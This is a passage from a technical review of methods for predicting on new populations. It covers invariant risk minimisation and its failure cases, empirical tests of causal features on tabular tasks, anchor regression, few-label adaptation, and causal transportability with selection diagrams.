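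Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

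| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The IRM figure overstates how well the method would work in practice. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRM partly by its accuracy on the test environment, which a real user could not measure. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random, using squared error, IRM still had a clearly lower test error than ERM. But the network that best satisfied the IRM objective in training did worse on the test environment than always predicting 0.

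*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposes a simpler penalty, on the variance of the risks across environments. The reasoning is that if a predictor's error changes between training environments, it may change further in the same direction later. Another version of the method makes this extrapolation explicit by weighting the training risks with numbers that add up to 1 but may be negative. In the chain, weights of −1 and 2 on the errors 0.56 and 0.78 give 1, the error the ERM predictor would have if the variance of the noise in X₂ rose to 5. Minimising the worst training error, a common alternative, does not extrapolate in this way and would still put a weight of 0.25 on X₂.

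Risk extrapolation can also help when the mix of cases changes, which IRM doesn't address. But it can't distinguish a poor predictor from a hard environment. If one hospital's outcomes are inherently noisier, even the right predictor has unequal risks, and the penalty can push the model towards equally bad predictions everywhere. Krueger and colleagues add that an invariant predictor may rely on relations that aren't causal, as the two-feature predictor did in environments A and B, so anyone choosing an intervention still needs a causal model.

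### How a misleading feature can pass the test

Misleading features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two hospitals record the same two incidental features of each scan. At the first hospital, the first feature averages 2 for patients with the disease and −2 for the others, while the second feature is noise. At the second hospital, the roles are reversed. Neither feature has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum averages 2 for patients with the disease and −2 for the others at both hospitals, with the same spread. If each feature has a variance of 1 and half the patients have the disease, the sum classifies 92% of patients correctly. An invariant feature that averaged 1 and −1, also with a variance of 1, would classify 84% correctly. IRM would accept the sum. At a third hospital, where both incidental features averaged −1 for patients with the disease and 1 for the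 others, the sum would classify only 8% correctly.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that this usually happens when there are few environments. In their model, the input is a linear mixture of invariant features and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. Even with unlimited data from each environment, the best solution to the IRM objective is the predictor that uses only invariant features if and only if there are more training environments than dimensions of the environmental features. Otherwise, except in special cases, some combination of environmental features will satisfy the condition and lower the training error, as the sum did. Data from one more hospital could have shown that the sum was not invariant. Colored MNIST has a single environmental feature, colour, so its two training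 environments are just enough by this count. But photographs and scans can differ between sites in far more ways than there are sites to train on.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear result is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an input looks like the training data, and uses every feature, as ERM would, when it does not. It matches the ideal predictor on almost all training cases, so it incurs almost no penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like ERM on almost every case, and can be wrong almost every time if the environmental features have reversed their relation to the label. Risk extrapolation fails under the same construction. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction depends on environments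 that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise what the training environments look like.

Their own counterexample avoids that objection because every environment contains the same four possible inputs. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input bit, X₁, matches Y 90% of the time in every environment. The other, X₂, matches Y 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table compares ERM with full IRM and with linear IRM, the condition that the gradient penalty enforces as λ grows. Losses are half the mean squared error.

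| Predictor | Prediction when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1 | Prediction when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM relies on the misleading bit even more than ERM does. Full IRM requires the average outcome among cases with the same prediction to be the same in every environment. Linear IRM tests only whether rescaling all the predictions at once would improve them, and errors on different inputs can cancel out in that test.

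More training environments wouldn't solve this problem. For squared error, the linear condition is that the average of Φ(Φ − Y) equals zero. In this example that average is a linear function of how often X₂ disagrees with Y, so if it is zero at two different rates of disagreement, it is zero at every rate. The bad predictor therefore meets the linear condition in every environment of this family, including the test environment, where it performs poorly. Linear IRM would choose the right predictor only if X₂ were a weaker signal in training, disagreeing with Y between 29% and 71% of the time on average. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with the probabilities from this example, IRM and ERM performed about equally on the test environment, a milder result than the theory predicts.

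Sampling error can also make IRM fail. In another example with two bits, Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three training environments by 0.005 or less, as sampling error might, and strict linear IRM switched from the right predictor to always predicting 0. Users therefore have to allow small violations of invariance by keeping λ finite, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

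### When the environments are different enough

An invariant relation found in training is useful only if the new environments resemble the old ones in some respect. Kamath and colleagues study full IRM when inputs and labels can take only finitely many values. They prove that if each environment's distribution is an analytic function of some underlying parameters, almost any two training environments are enough to identify every relation that is invariant across the whole family of environments. An analytic function is one whose behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere. If the function is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Full IRM also does not always select the best of the invariant relations it finds. Kamath and colleagues give a case with two invariant predictors, in which the one with the lower training loss has the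 higher loss in the worst environment.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues ask how much data the search needs. They study linear models with Gaussian noise, in which k of the d input dimensions are invariant and the rest are misleading. The invariant features have the same distribution everywhere, and environments differ only in how strongly each misleading feature responds to the label. If there are no such differences, no amount of data can separate the two kinds of feature. If the differences cover every misleading direction, the invariant features are generally identifiable. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, the same count as in Rosenfeld and colleagues, although fewer can suffice when the misleading features vary in only a few directions. The number of records needed from each environment is then proportional to

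k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where E is the number of environments and γ measures how much they differ. Below about half the threshold no method is reliable, and above about twice the threshold some method succeeds. Doubling the number of environments halves the records needed from each, so the total stays the same, but doubling the differences cuts the total to a quarter. A hospital group with a fixed budget for labelling would do better to add one very different site than several similar ones.

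Even with enough data, finding the invariant relation may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a reasonable number of records, but any fast algorithm that did so would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. This assumption resembles others in the theory of computation, though they do not claim to derive it from those. Fast or nearly fast methods suffice when the problem has extra structure, for example if the invariant relation involves only a few features, or if misleading features can be detected through simple correlations that change between environments.

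They also compared ERM and IRM on Colored MNIST and two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading feature is gender. In Waterbirds the task is to recognise the type of bird, and the misleading feature is the background. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group.

| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
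|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

Changing the data helped more than changing the training method. On the photographs, however, "high diversity" meant removing the bias that the environments shared, which weakens the shortcut and would help any method. In the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST, the environments did not differ, and IRM still led by 7 points. Comparing environments can't explain that lead, so part of IRM's advantage probably comes from something else, such as a general limit on how closely it fits the training data. In other researchers' tests on standard benchmarks, ERM has often done as well as the invariance methods.

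Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the diversity of the environments before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. For each feature, an analyst calculates the correlation with the outcome in every environment and subtracts the lowest from the highest. A large range suggests a misleading feature, and small ranges for all features suggest that the environments are too alike. The check depends on the causes having the same distribution in every environment. In environments A and B of the chain, where only the variance of X₁ differs, the correlation between X₁ and Y rises from 0.71 to 0.89, while the correlation between X₂ and Y rises only from 0.82 to 0.91. The cause, X₁, therefore looks less stable than the effect, X₂. Comparing regression coefficients, as Peters and colleagues do, gives the right answer here, because the coefficient from regressing Y on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments,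 while the coefficient from regressing Y on X₂ alone rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

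## Do causal features predict better on new populations?

The minimax guarantee for causal predictors holds only if the features include every direct cause and the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. Real datasets may meet neither condition. Researchers have therefore tested whether a bias towards invariant or causal features improves predictions for populations outside the training data.

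The first large test used images. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The paper introduced DomainBed, a suite of experiments that trains each method on some environments and tests it on another. Under realistic conditions, none of the methods they tested, including IRM and risk extrapolation, consistently did better than ERM. In 2023 Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt found much the same for tabular data, using a collection of datasets called TableShift.

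These results concern training methods. If IRM fails on photographs, it may not have found the causal features, which could still predict better. Tables with named columns allow a more direct test, because researchers can pick out the likely causes themselves.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt ran this test on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, most of them from TableShift. They used published research to help classify each task's features. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The arguably causal set also includes features that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. A feature counted as anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects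 it and the reverse is hard to argue.

For diabetes, the causal features are education, sex, marital status and a history of smoking. Body mass index is only arguably causal, because insulin therapy can make patients gain weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, and the state a person lives in fits none of the groups. The table shows the number of features in each group for four of the tasks.

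| Task | What distinguishes the new population | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region (New England) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Unemployment | Education (no high-school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (Medicare) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed to resist distribution shift, about 42,000 models in all. They chose the settings using only held-out records from the training populations. They then compared the feature sets by accuracy on the new population and by the shift gap, which is that accuracy minus accuracy on the training populations.

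Models with all features were the most accurate on both the training populations and the new one in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those with the causal features in all 16. The size of these differences varied widely. In the income task, Nastl and Hardt's charts show accuracies in New England from about 60% to about 80%, the highest being with all features. In the diabetes task, models scored about 83% on the new population with every set of features, down from about 87%. Most people do not have diabetes, so it is hard to be more accurate than a model that always answers "no".

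In seven tasks, models trained on the causal features gave nearly everyone the more common answer. Four or five facts such as age and sex are often too little information for a model to do more, so low accuracy alone does not show that these models generalise badly. The shift gap is a closer test of this, and it did not favour the causal features either. Models trained on all features had a significantly smaller gap in seven tasks. Those trained on the causal features had a smaller gap only for death in hospital, where the model predicted that everyone would survive, and a model that ignores its inputs can have a small gap without being useful.

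Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than always giving the same answer on the training populations, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the new population. Yet adding them to the causal features raised accuracy on the new population in all five tasks. One likely reason is that accuracy depends only on the final yes or no. In the lung clinic, weight loss raises the estimated probability of cancer from 9% to 37%, which is still below 50%, so the answer stays no. The same evidence can change the answer for someone whose other features already put the probability near 50%.

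Tests of causal training methods did not support the hypothesis either. These methods need at least two large training populations, which only eight tasks had. Nastl and Hardt tried five such methods on those eight tasks, including IRM and risk extrapolation, and none outperformed an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features.

They also used algorithms to select the causes. The invariant prediction method of Peters and colleagues could run on six tasks, and in four it rejected every subset of features. Such a test can reject a subset because of differences too small to matter for prediction when there are over 100,000 records, as in the income task. The method found no causes in the voting task. For unemployment it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week, which is an effect of unemployment. The PC algorithm,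 which infers arrows from conditional independences, identified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

The sorting surely contains mistakes, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, so they repeated the analysis with single features moved in or out. In 14 tasks they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. Subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, which was to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. The model was more accurate at new schools when it was not given the skill that the question tested. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

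### Why the causes lost

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind, but they do not claim to have refuted the theory. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* by looking at which assumptions failed. In three tasks (income, voting and public health coverage) with especially large differences between the feature sets, they examined how far each feature's relation to the outcome changed between populations. Many of the largest changes were in features labelled causal or arguably causal. In the income task, the relation changed most for place of birth and race. In the health coverage task, it changed markedly for age and difficulties with vision or thinking. For many non-causal features, it changed little or not at all.

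Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that hidden variables confounded the relations. The second explanation can hold even if every label is correct, and surveys seldom record every cause of an outcome. In the lung example, smoking is a cause of cancer, but in any model that left out dusty work, its relation to cancer was different in the town without dusty trades.

They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before using them. That check is hard to make in advance. The health coverage task did not have two large enough training populations, so an analyst would have needed labelled data from the new population to discover the instability. For tasks with several training populations, the method of Peters and colleagues performs a version of the check, but it usually identified no features.

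To show when causal features win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is a feature they call causal and r is a list of features they call non-causal. In training s = 1. When s stays at 1 in the test data, a regression on all features does better, and when s becomes −1, a regression on x alone does better.

However, r is an input to the equation that generates y, so by the usual definition the features in r are direct causes of y. Changing s therefore changes the mechanism of y itself, which the causal guarantee rules out. The simulation shows that dropping a feature whose effect reverses improves prediction, and it would show the same if the labels "causal" and "non-causal" were swapped. The change must also be large, because if r is independent of x and averages zero, dropping r reduces the error only when s is below one half. A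 proper demonstration would make r an effect of y, like the last variable in the three-variable chain. The argument about stable features in the real datasets remains plausible because it does not depend on the simulation.

Hidden causes can also explain why features that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome improve predictions. Suppose the records don't show who works in a dusty trade but do show who belongs to a trade union. Suppose also that 90% of people in dusty trades are union members, compared with 10% of everyone else. Membership does not cause cancer. In the town without dusty trades, the model that uses only smoking predicts a risk of 14% for smokers, but the true figure is 6%. A model that also uses union membership predicts about 9% for smokers who are not members and 16% for those who are. Only a tenth of the town's smokers are members, so the average prediction is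 just under 10%, and including membership removes about half of the error.

Several features in Nastl and Hardt's tasks could work this way. In the income task, accuracy in New England fell when they removed marital status, insurance through an employer or the year of the survey, all of which carry information about a person's economic circumstances.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, make hidden confounding the main explanation. They start from an identity for the information that a model's prediction Ŷ carries about the outcome Y, pooled over environments E. With φ for the features the model has learned and I(A; B) for the information that A and B carry about each other,

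I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term is the information the features carry about the outcome within an environment. The term I(Y; E | φ) measures concept shift, which is how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the features are known. The last term is information in the features that the prediction fails to use. Adding a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome, but is informative about it, raises the first term and lowers concept shift. Union membership does this for the clinic and the town because it is a partial proxy for dust, which differs between them. A related paper, *When Shift Happens* (2025), adds that when hidden confounding shifts, a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment, not only invariant ones.

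Reddy and colleagues also compared training methods using Nastl and Hardt's three nested sets of features. The table gives accuracy on new populations.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
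| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method predicts worst with the strictly causal features. Three of the five methods do slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all the features, so most of the gain over the strictly causal set comes from features whose causal status is uncertain, and little from those that are clearly not causes. IRM and risk extrapolation predict worse than the other methods whichever features they use.

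Reddy and colleagues also report sign consistency, which presumably measures how often a term of the identity and the model's accuracy change in the directions the identity suggests. It is 0.89 to 0.94 for concept shift, depending on the method, but only 0.19 to 0.36 for I(φ; E). If that reading is right, lower concept shift almost always accompanied higher accuracy. This fits the explanation from hidden confounding but does not prove it, because the terms change together and hidden confounders are not the only source of concept shift.

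### How large the shift has to be

Causal features can also predict worse than the full set of features because the new population differs too little from the training population. In the three-variable chain, using both the cause and the effect predicts better than using the cause alone until the effect's response to the outcome weakens to about 38% of its strength in training. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, using all features was also best unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

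*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) discusses a condition called spurious correlation reversal, which requires the misleading correlation in the training data to reverse in the test data, as the correlation between colour and label did in Colored MNIST. If the correlation only weakens a little, a model that relies on the shortcut can still score higher than one that doesn't, and the benchmark then rewards the behaviour that researchers wanted to expose. ERM's success on such a dataset is therefore little evidence of how it would perform under a reversal. Its failure on Colored MNIST also doesn't show how often reversals occur in practice.

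Large shifts do occur in real data. Nastl and Hardt cite Nestor and colleagues (2019), who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate. Models remained accurate when experts had first grouped together different recordings of the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt count this as support for causal modelling only if the groups reflect causal relationships. It may show only that consistent measurement helps. They also cite promising results for causally inspired training on photographs of wild animals.

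An analyst who expects a moderate shift can use a compromise between ERM and regression on the causes alone, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Anchor regression*. When the environments serve as the "anchors", the method splits a predictor's errors into the average error in each environment and the scatter around that average, then multiplies the squared averages by a constant γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and a larger γ reduces the weight on features whose shifts push the average error up or down. For linear models, the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case error over shifts that are in the directions seen in training and up to √γ times as strong.

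Suppose the effect in the three-variable chain is 1 unit too high in one training environment and 1 unit too low in the other. Setting γ = 4 then protects against shifts of up to 2 units.

| Predictor | Weights on cause and effect | Error with no shift | Error with a shift of 2 | Error with a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.50 |
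| Cause alone | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anchor regression has the lowest error at the edge of the range it was built for, but beyond that range, predicting from the cause alone soon gives lower error. The user has to choose γ by judging how different future populations will be, because this can't be determined from the training environments.

### A few labelled cases from the new population

A hospital that adopts a model can often label some of its own cases, and then it no longer needs protection against every possible shift. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask what causal knowledge adds in this situation. Their learner has many records from the old population, n labelled records from the new one, and a list of candidate sets of features, any of which might be invariant. It fits one linear model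 to the old data for each candidate set, then uses the new records to choose among the models.

In the main example, a disease score has two causes and two symptoms, and every noise term has a variance of 1. Both causes and the first symptom shift by an amount t in the new population, but the second symptom does not. The table gives the mean squared error of models trained on plentiful data from the old population.

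| Features | Error in the new population | At t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First cause only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Using all the features predicts best until t reaches about 1.2. Beyond that, the causes together with the stable symptom predict best, with half the error of the causes alone. The last row shows a danger in the method of Peters and colleagues. When only the first cause differs between two training environments, the method returns only that cause. The answer is correct, since the feature is a cause, but a predictor built on it alone has no protection when the other cause shifts.

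The selection procedure first fits a model using only half of the new records and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidates remain, it returns the model fitted to the new records, so a bad list of candidates can do little harm. Otherwise, it blends the remaining candidates using the other half of the new records, discards those far from the blend, and repeats until no more are discarded.

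Whether this succeeds depends on how different the candidates' errors are in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their procedure. Given enough old data and a nearly perfect best candidate, the procedure matches that candidate if every other one is worse by at least about

log(number of candidates) / n.

Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new records may require a difference of about the square root of this quantity. With 16 candidates and 200 new records, the two thresholds are about 0.014 and 0.12, ignoring constants. The result covers linear models with bounded data and requires n to be somewhat larger than the number of features.

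A lower bound shows that no algorithm could do much better. If two candidates' errors differ by Δ and n is below some constant divided by Δ, then even with unlimited old data, records from populations where the first candidate is better look too much like records from populations where the second is better. Any method that must pick one of the two therefore has a probability of picking the worse one that does not fall to zero. A method that may blend them or do anything else still risks an excess error of at least Δ/8. The proof covers only two candidates, and Kostin and colleagues leave open whether a longer list requires the extra factor of log(number of candidates).

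When the difference between two candidates is too small to detect, choosing the worse one adds only Δ to the error. The causal shortlist is most useful when the shift is large. The error of an unstable model grows with t², so a few new records are enough to reveal it. In simulations of the example above, the procedure did well after small shifts, when it kept the model with all features, and after large ones, when it switched to the invariant model. After medium shifts, with four new records, its error rose above that of the invariant model, generally by more when the list of candidates was longer. Eight records reduced this excess error considerably. Knowing more of the causal graph shortens the list, so in this setting causal knowledge partly substitutes for labelled cases.

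Kostin and colleagues also ran the procedure on real data, including measurements of gene activity in human cells under different interventions. They tried to predict the activity of one gene from nine others. Invariance tests on the training environments accepted no set of genes, probably because many unmeasured variables affect the system, so the researchers gave the procedure all 512 possible subsets of the nine genes. This experiment can show whether the procedure selects well from a long list, but it can't measure the value of causal knowledge because the list contained none.

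## Using a causal diagram to carry results to a new population

The invariance methods require several training environments, and the selection procedure of Kostin and colleagues requires labelled cases from the new population. An analyst who knows how two populations differ can sometimes do without both by putting that knowledge into a causal diagram, which then serves as the inductive bias. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the basic problem transportability. Researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know the causal effect in a second, which they can only observe.

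### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

A selection diagram is a causal graph that both populations share, with extra nodes labelled S. An arrow from an S node to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the populations. If no S node points to a variable, the analyst assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. An analyst could avoid these assumptions by attaching an S node to every variable, but then nothing from the first population would apply to the second.

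In Pearl and Bareinboim's main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. Age z affects both who seeks treatment x and the outcome y. The only S node points to age. With an asterisk for New York, the derivation takes three lines:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x))

= Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

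= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

The first line averages over age groups. The second holds because treatment can't change anyone's age. The third holds because the cities differ only in their age distributions, so people of the same age respond the same way in both. The first factor of the result comes from the trial and the second from a New York census.

Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in young people and 30 in old people. In a city where 70% of people are young, the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. In a city where 40% are young, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points.

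Demographers have reweighted by age like this for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add a condition for when it is valid. The variables z must precede treatment, and once we set x and know z, the S nodes must give no further information about y. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, it doesn't matter here if treatment and outcome have a hidden common cause, or if New Yorkers are more eager to seek treatment.

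The condition can fail even when the data look the same. Suppose the researchers recorded fluency in English instead of age, and that fluency depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. In the trial city, 70% of people are young and 75% are fluent. The average effect is 14 points among fluent people and 22 among the rest. In the new city, only 60% are fluent. Reweighting by fluency gives 17.2 points, which is wrong under both of the simplest explanations for the lower fluency. If the cities have the same age mix and people in the new city learn English later, the effect is still 16. If fluency depends on age in the same way in both cities, only 28% of people in the new city are young, and the effect is 24.4. The analyst can't tell which explanation is right from records of fluency, treatment and recovery, and so has to know where the S node belongs.

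### When the measured variable follows treatment

The formula changes if z comes after treatment. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol and partly in other ways. Suppose also that the drug lowers cholesterol less in the new population, so an S node points to cholesterol.

| | Heart attack risk with normal cholesterol | Heart attack risk with high cholesterol | Share with normal cholesterol in the trial | Share with normal cholesterol in the new population |
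|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 4% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Untreated | 6% | 12% | 30% | 30% |

The treated and untreated now need different weights:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x).

In the trial, the drug cut the risk from 10.2% to 5.2%, a reduction of 5 points. In the new population, it would cut the risk from 10.2% to 7%, a reduction of 3.2 points. If half the new population already took the drug, the age formula would weight both groups by the overall share with normal cholesterol, 40%. This would leave out the drug's effect through cholesterol and give a reduction of 2 points.

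The new formula requires that no hidden cause affects both treatment and cholesterol. Otherwise P*(z | x), which comes from observation, would differ from P*(z | do(x)). Pearl and Bareinboim note that in that case researchers could run a second trial that measures only cholesterol, which would cost more than observing but would not require waiting for heart attacks. Longer chains of variables produce longer formulas, from which researchers can also learn what they can leave unmeasured.

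### A diagram with no formula

Some diagrams have no transport formula. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives the smallest example, which has an arrow from treatment to outcome, a hidden common cause of the two, and an S node that points to the outcome. Without the hidden cause, records from the new population would be enough, because P*(y | do(x)) would equal P*(y | x). Without the S node, the trial result would carry over unchanged. Because the diagram has both, neither method gives the effect in the new population.

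Their proof constructs two causal models that agree on all the available data. In both, half the people choose treatment, as if by the flip of a hidden coin. In the trial population, people recover only if they get the opposite of what they would have chosen. So nobody who chooses freely recovers, but half of each trial group does. In the new population, everyone who chooses freely recovers. In one model, this is because people in the new population recover only if they get what they would have chosen, so 50% would recover if everyone were treated. In the other, everyone in the new population recovers regardless of treatment, so 100% would recover if everyone were treated.

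Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that works for any selection diagram. It returns a formula for carrying the result to the new population whenever one exists, and otherwise finds a structure in the diagram that rules one out. Extra assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, such as that effects add up, can make an answer possible when the diagram alone does not.

### Bounding the worst case

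Even when no formula gives the result in the new population, it may still be possible to set useful limits on it. In the two-model example, half of the new population took the treatment and everyone in that half recovered, so treating everyone must cure at least 50%. The two models give the lowest and highest possible values, 50% and 100%.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, apply this idea to prediction. They assume a selection diagram and labelled data from one or more source populations, but no data from the new population. They ask how large a given predictor's error could be in any new population that fits the data and the diagram, a problem they call partial transportability.

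For variables with finitely many values, Jalaldoust and colleagues can search all the possible causal models. If x and y are both yes-or-no variables, y can respond to x in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as x or the opposite of x. A causal model then reduces to eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of x and a type of response. The source data restrict these probabilities, and so does the diagram. If y has the same mechanism in a source and in the new population, each type of response must be as common in one as in the other. Maximising the error in the new population under these restrictions gives a tight bound, meaning that some permitted population reaches it. For larger problems, they replace the probabilities with a neural network for each mechanism, and populations that share a mechanism in the diagram also share its network.

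One simulation shows why the diagram can be more useful than a list of causes. The outcome has ten observed causes and a hidden cause that also affects another variable, w. A further variable, z, is an effect of the outcome and copies it 90% of the time; otherwise it copies w. The mechanisms that generate the ten causes and w can change between populations, but those that generate the outcome and z stay the same.

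| Features used | Error in the first source | Error in the second source | Error in one new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and w | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The effect z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The best choice for an unknown population is z, even though it is anti-causal, because the diagram guarantees that its mechanism will not change.

Jalaldoust and colleagues then search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, using a procedure they call causal robust optimisation. It finds a permitted population in which the current predictor does badly and adds data generated from that population to a collection. It then retrains the predictor to minimise its highest error on any dataset in the collection, and repeats these steps until the search finds no population with a much higher error. In the simulation, the procedure settled on z, with a reported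 worst-case error of 5%. But the simulation's equations allow errors of up to 10%, since w could differ from the outcome in every case. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the true maximum, and a search that stops early makes a predictor look safer than it is.

They also tested the procedure on Colored MNIST, with a diagram in which only the mechanism for colour could change. The search estimated these worst-case errors:

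| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group DRO | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Causal robust optimisation | about 25% |

The procedure took three rounds. The second predictor relied on colour, so the search produced a population with the colours reversed, and the third predictor used the shape of the digit. The method's worst-case error of 25% is the lowest possible. Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison with other methods is unequal, because only theirs receives the diagram. A classifier trained on grey images also had a worst-case error of 25%, so anyone who knew that colour was unreliable could have matched the result by removing it.

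### Representation transplants

An analyst can't draw a diagram for every pixel of a photograph, so Jalaldoust and Bareinboim assume one simple diagram for every task. In it, a hidden variable affects both the input and the label, and the label's mechanism is the same in every population. In their earlier example of panels answering moral questions, the hidden variable could be the respondents' values. To make a prediction, a model first infers the hidden variable from the input, in a way that differs between populations. It then predicts the label from the input and the hidden variable, using the same rule for every population.

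Their method works with the list of numbers w by which a pretrained network represents an input. They assume that a matrix Aₛ extracts from w the information for the first step in population s, and that a matrix D extracts the information for the second step in every population. A representation transplant from population s to population t changes w to

w′ = w + L(Aₛᵀ − Aₜᵀ)w,

where the matrix L satisfies AₛᵀL = I for every population and DᵀL = 0. It follows that Aₜᵀw′ = Aₛᵀw and Dᵀw′ = Dᵀw. Both steps give the same result for w′ in the new population as for w in the old one, so the correct prediction is the same too. This lets the method turn labelled source data into labelled data for a hypothetical population. The source data don't determine the matrices, so the method searches for values that fit the data but make the current predictor do badly, and then retrains as before.

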